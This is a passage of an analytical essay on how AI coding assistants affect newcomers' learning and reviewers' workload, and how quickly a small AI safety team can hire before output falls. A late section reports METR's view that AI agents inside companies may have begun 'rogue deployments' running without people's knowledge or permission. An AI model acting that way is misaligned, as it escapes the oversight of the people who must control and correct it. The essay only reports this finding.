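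How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been more curious. But the extra time was so short that asking for explanations looks like a worthwhile precaution.

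The experiment measured what participants remembered within about an hour, and they had been told to work as fast as they could. A newcomer who uses a library every day for six months might easily catch up. The assistant was also much weaker than current coding agents, which can complete a whole task from one request. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning more, because users have less reason to think about each step.

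*From Junior to Senior* (2026) quotes a junior developer who said that after using an agent, "I might be faster this time but I might not be faster next time." AI can make a newcomer more productive on today's task without shortening the time until that person can do an incumbent's hardest work, and it can even lengthen that time. Managers who track only finished tasks would see the higher productivity but not the lack of progress in ramp-up.

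*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) recommends that newcomers work out a first approach before asking AI for code, and that projects then give them tasks to do without AI. Those tasks would let a mentor test directly whether the newcomer has learned anything, but they mean a few hours of slower work.

### More code for incumbents to review

A newcomer with an AI assistant may ask fewer questions but still take up more of an incumbent's time. Suppose, for illustration, that a newcomer needs three hours of answers a week and submits four changes that each take 45 minutes to review. The incumbent spends six hours a week, a mentoring load of 15%. If AI halves the time spent on questions but doubles the number of changes, the incumbent spends 7.5 hours, and the load rises to 19%. There is evidence that review work has grown.

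Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects before and after the release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. They compared developers and projects using the programming languages Copilot first officially supported with those using other languages. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Changes also needed 2.4% more rework before a project accepted them.

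The pattern fits a shift of work from newcomers to incumbents, but extra reviewing can't explain the whole drop in commits. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, or about 16 fewer commits per added review. Core contributors' pull requests didn't fall significantly relative to other people's, so some of them may have put the same work into fewer, larger commits. The increase in reviews is statistically weak in the main analysis, and the data end in July 2022, when Copilot mostly suggested code as people typed. The study is better evidence of the shift's direction than of its current size.

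More recently, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a large software company where nearly everyone has access to AI. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 developers who did a lot of reviewing and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. In the survey, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Sixty percent said they met changes that were too large more often than before, and 13% said less often. Half said it was more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, and a quarter said it was less common.

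These are opinions, and the comparison relies on memory. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, so developers annoyed by reviewing may be overrepresented. But the answers weren't all negative. Respondents said authors now ignored their comments less often, and reported no clear change in how often code broke the team's conventions.

AI may also make it harder to reduce supervision as a newcomer improves. Reviewers used to look less closely at changes from people they trusted. One developer told Newman and colleagues that this no longer worked, because an author's record is a poor guide to code that an AI wrote, and every change now needed the scrutiny once given to an intern's code. If that is common, the mentoring load won't fall with experience the way it does in the models.

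Review also seems to teach newcomers less. In the survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer described being a go-between whose comments went straight back to the author's AI. This could weaken one of the main benefits of sitting together, which at the American retailer was that newer engineers got more feedback from colleagues. Organizers of events for new contributors to quantum software similarly complain in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* that unchecked AI contributions have moved maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing.

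Using AI for code reviews hasn't solved the problem so far. Most respondents who used it said it made their reviews better and faster, but Newman and colleagues found that AI users had no less trouble keeping up than non-users, and by one measure slightly more. Overloaded reviewers may be quicker to adopt the tools, so this doesn't show that the tools fail. Respondents preferred remedies that gave reviewing more time and recognition, or that made code authors check their own work first. Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors run an AI review and fix what it finds before a colleague sees the change. When the code author is a newcomer, this moves some of the checking from the incumbent back to the newcomer, who is supposed to be learning.

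### An AI agent instead of a junior hire

A team with too much work can now give some of it to an AI agent instead of hiring a junior developer. Newman and colleagues note that some companies, including OpenAI and the security company StrongDM, already have agents build software with little or no human involvement. An agent can start the same day, so it is usually the better choice for a project that will end before a new hire could break even.

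The comparison is closer over a longer period. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a task would take an incumbent ten hours. An agent that needs one hour of instructions and two hours of checking saves seven of them. A newcomer in the second month who needs four hours of help and review saves six. A year later, the newcomer may need half an hour and can help check other people's work. The agent will need less checking only if a better model comes out or the team writes down the agent's mistakes. For many routine tasks, the agent's advantage is already much larger than in this example.

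Developers interviewed for *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) expected juniors to ask questions, watch how the team works and learn its unwritten rules from feedback, but didn't expect the same initiative from AI agents. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees blocked a change and received a very similar one a month later, because the AI had no information about the first decision. This may not be typical, since more survey respondents said repeated mistakes had become rarer than said they had become more common. Written records help with this problem, and documentation is more worthwhile than it used to be because the same document can instruct both an agent and a newcomer.

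The choice also depends on whether people must keep checking what agents produce. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they needn't. It says agents can now find defects, enforce standards and keep a team informed more cheaply than human reviewers, who at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews. It also predicts that if agents write code but people must approve it, the bottleneck will just move to review. The survey results fit that prediction. StrongDM already forbids human review, while the Debian software project and the security organization OWASP require it for every change.

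The two policies may suit different work. A second agent can do most of the checking if automatic tests can show that a program works as intended. But when the hard part is deciding what the program should do, or when a rare failure would be very damaging, the team needs someone who understands the work well enough to disagree with the agent.

Junior staff used to learn by doing tasks that AI agents now do. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea, and concluded that senior staff working with AI were taking on entry-level work. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, and the students and graduates had not yet started their careers. Yu and Moon also acknowledge that entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be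 the only cause.

A single company can easily ignore the loss because it can hire experienced people whom others have trained. That is harder in a specialized field with few such people. A team of four that adds agents still has only four people who can judge the results, and each agent gives them more to check.

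## How fast a small AI safety team can grow before its output falls

Suppose an AI safety team has eight people, three of whom can supervise. Each newcomer needs half of one supervisor's time at first, and steadily less over the following year. This team can take on two people at once, or about four spread over a year. If four start together with full support, output first falls by the work of two people, and the team takes eight months to make up the loss.

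These results rest on assumed inputs because nobody appears to have measured ramp-up time (T) or mentoring load (m) in an AI safety team. The available evidence is headcounts, interviews with managers, and mentors' statements about how often they meet the people they supervise.

### How fast safety teams are growing

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It had about 20 people when it advertised for its first dedicated recruiter (*Technical Recruiter*, online by November 2024). It had about 25 when it advertised for an operations lead (*Operations Lead*, online by April 2025), and it warned applicants that many of its processes "are not figured out." In November 2026 its staff page named 25 technical and seven operations staff, and METR also has leaders and policy staff. It therefore grew from about 25 people to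 at least 32, or by at least 28%, in a little over a year and a half.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Its 2026 job advertisement, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, describes a team of about 35 with an "ambitious target" to grow by at least 50%, but gives no date for reaching it.

Other safety teams also started small. Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, had ten staff in October 2021. The technical team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had more than 30 researchers by May 2024.

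A team's headcount doesn't grow when it replaces someone who left, so headcount growth understates the number of newcomers. It also doesn't show whether the field as a whole is growing, because some hires are experienced people from other teams in the field. For example, METR's technical staff now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who did some of Redwood's best-known research.

### How much supervision newcomers get

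MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that a shortage of senior people who can supervise is a major obstacle to growth at technical organizations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organizations look for people who need little supervision. Some larger organizations had room for more people but faced internal limits on headcount.

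MATS reports no hours from its interviews and describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. It also trains candidates for these organizations, so it has some interest in finding that they need well-prepared people. But the shortage it describes is plausible, because a research lead can have too many other duties to spend most of the week teaching. FAR.AI, another safety organization, advertised in *Research Lead* (2026) for someone to set a research agenda, lead a team and mentor its members while still writing code and running experiments. The same person could also direct grants to outside researchers.

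The only recorded figures for mentoring time come from fellowships. After its summer 2023 program, MATS wrote that mentors often had only about one or two hours a week to discuss research with participants. *What I like about MATS and research management* gives the default as one 30-minute meeting a week. Redwood's mentors offer a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, Slack messages and possibly daily stand-ups (short progress meetings), according to MATS's *Redwood Research*.

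Two hours a week is 5% of a 40-hour week, far below the 15–18% that American employers reported for the first three months of an ordinary job. The fellowship figures reflect how much time mentors can spare, which may be much less than a new employee needs, and they leave out time spent reading drafts and code. MATS also gives each participant a research manager, who helps with nearly everything outside the research, such as keeping to a plan.

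Research managers seem to save mentors some work, though the size of the benefit is unclear. In a MATS survey after the winter 2023–24 program, the median participant guessed that research management had helped them get 10% more done and gain ten productive hours. The program's main phase lasts ten weeks, so ten hours is only about 2.5% of a full-time participant's working time.

A small team rarely has anyone in this role. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues found that organizations with fewer than ten staff seldom felt a strong need for dedicated managers, because the founders usually had management skills, but that the need became strong as organizations approached 20 people. In the discussion below the report, one participant estimated that a manager lets a team add five to ten more researchers. That is 10–20%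 of a manager's time per researcher, but it includes managing people who are already fully productive.

In the calculation below, mentoring a new hire takes 50% of a supervisor's working time at first, and this share falls in a straight line to zero over 12 months. This is a cautious assumption. It comes to about 230 hours in the first three months, which is two and a half times what American employers reported in 1992. Over the whole year, it comes to three months of the supervisor's working time.

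### Is ramp-up longer in research than in software?

Software developers took a few months to a year to catch up on routine tasks, and longer on harder ones. Much AI safety work is programming, so these figures are a reasonable starting point, though one could argue for adjusting them up or down.

Ramp-up may take longer for researchers than for developers because research questions are less settled. A new developer can check a bug fix by running the tests, but a new researcher can spend two months on a well-run experiment that answers an unimportant question, and may not notice until a more experienced colleague points it out. MATS's interviewees described a skill they called research taste, which means choosing promising directions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

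Research taste also takes time to become apparent. Interviewees told MATS that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Planning for new hires to be fully productive within three months would therefore be optimistic.

Hires from outside the field have more to learn. According to yams and colleagues, even strong experimentalists can need six months or more to build up specialized knowledge. People who develop new research directions usually need longer before they produce anything useful. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career transition they had made. Finding a job may have contributed as much to that difficulty as learning the work.

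On the other hand, a small research project can be easier to join than a large software product. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that their first paper on AI control, which tested ways to stop an untrustworthy AI from causing harm, took an average of two or three people about four months. Somebody joining such a project has a few months' worth of code to learn, while a new hire at Microsoft must learn a large system.

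Greenblatt thinks many research projects are slow because too many people work on them and wait for one another. A few people who are responsible for the whole project can often finish sooner, though Greenblatt accepts that this may be inefficient for a big project. Shlegeris remembers more benefit from dividing the work, since the two of them developed separate test settings at the same time. A small group can still be slow. The follow-up paper took 16 or 17 months, and for part of that period only one person worked on it full-time.

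These recollections suggest that a growing safety team should start new projects rather than add people to existing ones. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes separate monitoring and governance teams, and the governance team covers three areas. A newcomer to one line of work doesn't need to master the others. But each project needs someone who can lead it, and in a small team that person is probably also a supervisor.

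Fellowships can shorten ramp-up by letting people do some of it before they start the job. MATS participants get about three months of research experience, and those who meet a minimum standard can continue for another six or 12 months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* says that over 80% of the first group in a similar program now work full-time in AI safety. That figure shows that employers want these people, but it doesn't measure how fast they become productive, and the program had selected promising applicants. Former interns at Microsoft ramped up only slightly faster than other new hires. A year of research in the same field should help more than a summer internship, but nobody has compared the two.

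New hires who have already worked with the team probably need the least time to ramp up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that METR hired some of its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time, as well as researchers from top PhD programs. The contractors already knew METR's systems and presumably had less to learn about them than the researchers did.

AI tools help newcomers run experiments sooner, but they may not help them develop judgment any faster. People interviewed by MATS said senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it.

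A T of about six months seems reasonable for a former fellow who joins a well-defined project, and 12 months or more for someone who has to choose good research questions alone. Both figures are judgments based on indirect evidence.

### A team of eight

Suppose each of the three supervisors gives newcomers at most 40% of their time, or two days a week. Together they provide at most the equivalent of 1.2 full-time supervisors. Suppose also that T is 12 months and that newcomers' productivity rises in a straight line from zero to that of a typical incumbent.

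Two newcomers who start together need 1.0 full-time supervisor at first, which is within the limit. A third would raise the need to 1.5. If the team instead hires one person every three months, the earlier hires need less help by the time the next one arrives. The load then peaks at 1.25 when the fourth starts and stays slightly over the limit for about nine days. Hiring in pairs is much less efficient, because the team would have to wait nearly ten months before taking a second pair.

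If four people start together and get all the help they need, each supervisor has to spend two-thirds of their time on them. With a supervisor weight (w) of 1, the team's output at first falls by two people's work, to that of six people. By the formulas given earlier, output returns to its old level after four months, when the team is four person-months of work behind. It breaks even after eight months and is 12 person-months ahead at the end of the first year.

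The supervisors might instead stop at 40%, which would at first give each of the four newcomers only 60% of the help they need. If the newcomers learn proportionally more slowly until the supervisors catch up, ramp-up takes 13.6 months instead of 12.

| Plan for four hires (w = 1) | Largest fall in output | Break-even point, from the first start date | Net gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
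| All together, with full support | 2.0 people's work | 8 months | 12 months of work |
| All together, supervisors stop at 40% | 1.2 people's work | 9 months | 7 months of work |
| One every three months | 0.6 people's work | 11 months | 2 months of work |

Spreading out the hires nearly eliminates the fall in output, but the team gains much less in the first year because three of the four start later. On these numbers, a team that cares only about total output that year should hire all four at once, even if they get too little help.

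The middle row is the least certain. It assumes that a newcomer who gets 60% of the help they need learns at 60% of the normal speed. But in research, a newcomer without guidance may go in the wrong direction for weeks and learn very little. A supervisor who reviews four people's work in a hurry may also miss errors that end up in a published result, which the model doesn't count.

The capacity of 1.2 also holds only if any supervisor can help any newcomer. If each supervisor leads a different project and is the only one who understands it, none can fully support even one newcomer, who needs 50% of a supervisor's time when only 40% is available. The team could then take one person per project, each somewhat short of help for the first two or three months. Two newcomers on the same project would at first get less than half the help they need, even while the other supervisors had time to spare.

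### What changes the result

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time for the plan in which four people start together with full support. The figures are in units of a typical hire's work.

| Case | Fall in output at the start | Output back to its old level | Break-even point | Net result after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 12 months, w = 1 | 2 people | 4 months | 8 months | +12 months |
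| T = 6 months, w = 1 | 2 people | 2 months | 4 months | +30 months |
| T = 12 months, w = 2 | 4 people | 6 months | 12 months | 0 |
| T = 12 months, w = 3 | 6 people | 7.2 months | 15 months | −12 months |
| T = 6 months, w = 3 | 6 people | 3.6 months | 7.5 months | +18 months |
| T = 12, w = 1, one newcomer quits after 6 months | 2 people | 4 months | 8.5 months | +8 months |
| T = 12, w = 1, one supervisor quits after 6 months | 2 people | 4 months | 9.5 months | +6 months |
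| T = 12, w = 1, recruiting takes 10 working days per hire | 2 people | 4 months | 8.9 months | +10 months |

If w is 3, the three supervisors normally do as much work as nine typical hires, and the whole team of eight does as much as 14. Losing six typical hires' worth of work would therefore cut the team's output from 14 to 8 at first, a fall of about 43%, compared with 25% when w is 1.

Supervisors' time may well be worth 2 or 3 times a typical hire's if organizations have money and applicants but too few people who can supervise. At that weight, a team with a 12-month ramp-up gains nothing in the first year.

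A newcomer who quits does surprisingly little harm to the team's output in this model, since the other three carry on as before. Losing a supervisor is much worse when w is high. If the extra mentoring drives one supervisor to leave after six months and nobody takes over that person's own work, the team breaks even after 9.5 months when w is 1, 18 months when it is 2, and 42 months when it is 3. This loss should count against hiring only if hiring caused it. Supervisors who took the job to do research but spend two-thirds of their time on newcomers have an obvious reason to look for another job.

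The figure of ten days of recruiting per hire is invented and could easily be too low. For general applications, METR (2026) describes one to three work tests, one or two interviews and, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks. If each candidate on a four-week trial takes half of a supervisor's time, and half of the candidates get the job, trials alone take a month of supervisor time per hire. The team of eight would then break even after 9.7 months. Some of that time is useful, because a successful candidate starts learning the job during the trial and the team avoids a bad hire.

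Recruiting also delays the point at which a new hire benefits the team. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* gives a goal of having successful candidates start within three months of applying. A team that met this goal and then took eight months to break even on the hire could wait up to 11 months from the application.

The answer depends most on ramp-up time. Doubling T to 24 months would delay the break-even point from 8 months to 16 and halve the number of people the supervisors could train in a year. Doubling the initial mentoring load would also halve that number, but it would delay the break-even point only to 12 months. Doubling the supervisor weight would also delay the break-even point to 12 months, but it would not change how many people the supervisors have time to train.

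The mentoring load is even less certain than T. If newcomers needed 20% of a supervisor's time at first instead of 50%, six could start together without exceeding the limit, and the team would break even in four months. If they needed only the 5% that fellowship mentors can spare, supervision would hardly limit growth. A team can estimate its own mentoring load by having supervisors record the hours they spend mentoring the next hire in the first month.

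### Growing year after year

One round of hiring is easier to absorb than continuous growth, because the next newcomers arrive before the last ones have become productive. If a team grows at a steady rate and doubles in time D, and nobody leaves, then

**newcomer ratio = 2^(T/D) − 1**

The incumbents are the people who were on the team T months ago, and everyone who has joined since is a newcomer. If a team grew from eight to 16 people in the past year and T is 12 months, it has eight of each, so the ratio of newcomers to incumbents is 1.0. If T is six months, about 11 of the 16 are already fully productive, and the ratio is 0.41.

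| Growth | Newcomer ratio, T = 6 months | T = 12 months | T = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 50% a year | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Doubling every year | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Doubling every six months | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

The bottom row gives one to three newcomers per incumbent for a ramp-up of six to 12 months, which fits Larson's estimate of up to two at Uber.

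Departures quickly raise the ratio of newcomers to incumbents in a small team. If a team of eight grows to 12 in a year and nobody leaves, it has four newcomers and eight incumbents, a ratio of 0.5. If two of the original eight leave and the team still reaches 12, it has six of each, a ratio of 1.0. Headcount grows by 50% in both cases.

Supervisors' limited time caps this ratio. Suppose three in eight incumbents can always supervise, so that some newcomers become supervisors once they are fully productive. If each supervisor still gives at most 40% of their time and newcomers need the same help as before, the team can sustain a ratio of about 0.56. That allows growth of about 140% a year if T is six months, 56% if it is 12 months and 34% if it is 18. A team that wants to double every year needs a ramp-up well under 12 months, more supervisors or newcomers who need less help.

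Apollo's target of 50% growth would be just within this limit if Apollo took a year to reach it, T was 12 months, and Apollo had the same share of supervisors as the invented team. Apollo may have a larger share, or hire people who need less help. The mild congestion estimated on GitHub wouldn't by itself rule out even yearly doubling, and the limit in this model comes from supervisors' time.

If no newcomers learn to supervise, the original three can still train only about four people a year. The team would grow 50% in the first year, but only 20% a year once it had 20 members. Teaching newcomers to supervise takes longer than teaching them to run experiments, but a team has to do it to keep growing.

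### Should a team accept a temporary fall in output?

The argument for accepting the loss is that it is temporary, while the gain continues. With a 12-month ramp-up and a supervisor weight (w) of 1, hiring four people puts the team at most four person-months behind. By the end of the second year, the team is 60 person-months ahead, or 36 if w is 3. Some of the new hires may also become supervisors. If two of the four can supervise after a year, the team's capacity rises from 1.2 to 2.0 full-time supervisors, and it can train about two-thirds more people in the following year.

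There also seems to be plenty of work for new people. Several of the people yams and colleagues interviewed said they wanted dozens more researchers to run experiments. Apollo Research says that its monitoring work has many easy improvements left and little time, and that its main obstacle is a lack of people. Apollo says this in recruitment material, where employers have a reason to say it, but it fits the interviews.

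The case against growing quickly is strongest for a team that hasn't yet decided what it is trying to produce. Redwood's leaders came to think that scaling up too quickly was their most important early mistake. They had hired before they were clear about what research they wanted to produce, and the growth strained inexperienced managers and made the organization a worse place to work for some staff. A new hire can't learn to do the job as well as an incumbent while the incumbents are still deciding what the job is. T then depends on how long the team takes to settle its direction, and extra mentoring may not shorten it.

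A team's average output can also hide the loss of work that only one person can do. Suppose only one supervisor can review an AI company's safety claims before a new model comes out. If mentoring delays the review by a month, extra experiments a year later won't make up for it. A team can protect such work by reserving that person's time and taking fewer newcomers.

Short AI timelines, the view that AI systems able to do most human work will arrive within a few years, can be a reason either to hire now or to hold off. METR's report for March to June 2026 says that AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without people's knowledge or permission, and that more robust ones would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. If the most important work has to happen in the next six months, a team with a 12-month ramp-up should avoid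 hiring people who need much supervision, because they would still be a net loss at the end of that period, even when w is 1. But if the important period begins in a year and lasts for several, the team should hire now, because waiting would move the fall in output into the time when the work matters most.

Nobody knows when a team's work will stop mattering, either because AI has taken it over or because it is too late to help, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for hiring. Suppose the chance of this happening is the same every month. With a 12-month ramp-up, hiring still increases the team's useful output on average if the expected time left is more than about four months when w is 1, seven and a half months when w is 2, and 11 months when w is 3. These thresholds are shorter than the break-even points because the work might matter for much longer than expected, and new hires would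 then contribute for years. The calculation leaves out recruiting time and assumes that a month of work is equally valuable whenever it happens.

That last assumption may be wrong, because AI is also changing the work that new hires would do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's report for March to June found that, when results were easy to check, AI agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on tasks requiring strategic judgment. Someone hired to run routine experiments could reach full productivity just as agents take over that job.

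In late 2025, MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste and the ability to direct AI systems to rise. These changes now look likely to come sooner. They weaken the case for hiring many people to run experiments. They may strengthen the case for hiring people who can learn to choose research questions and judge results, but those people probably take the longest to ramp up and need the most help from supervisors.

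The team of eight could reasonably start with two people now, preferably former fellows or contractors who already know the work, and add a third only when the supervisors' recorded hours show they have time. It could hire four at once if it can postpone some of its own research for several months and expects them to stay well beyond the first year. For work due within six months, it would do better to give routine tasks to AI agents or hire someone who needs almost no supervision.
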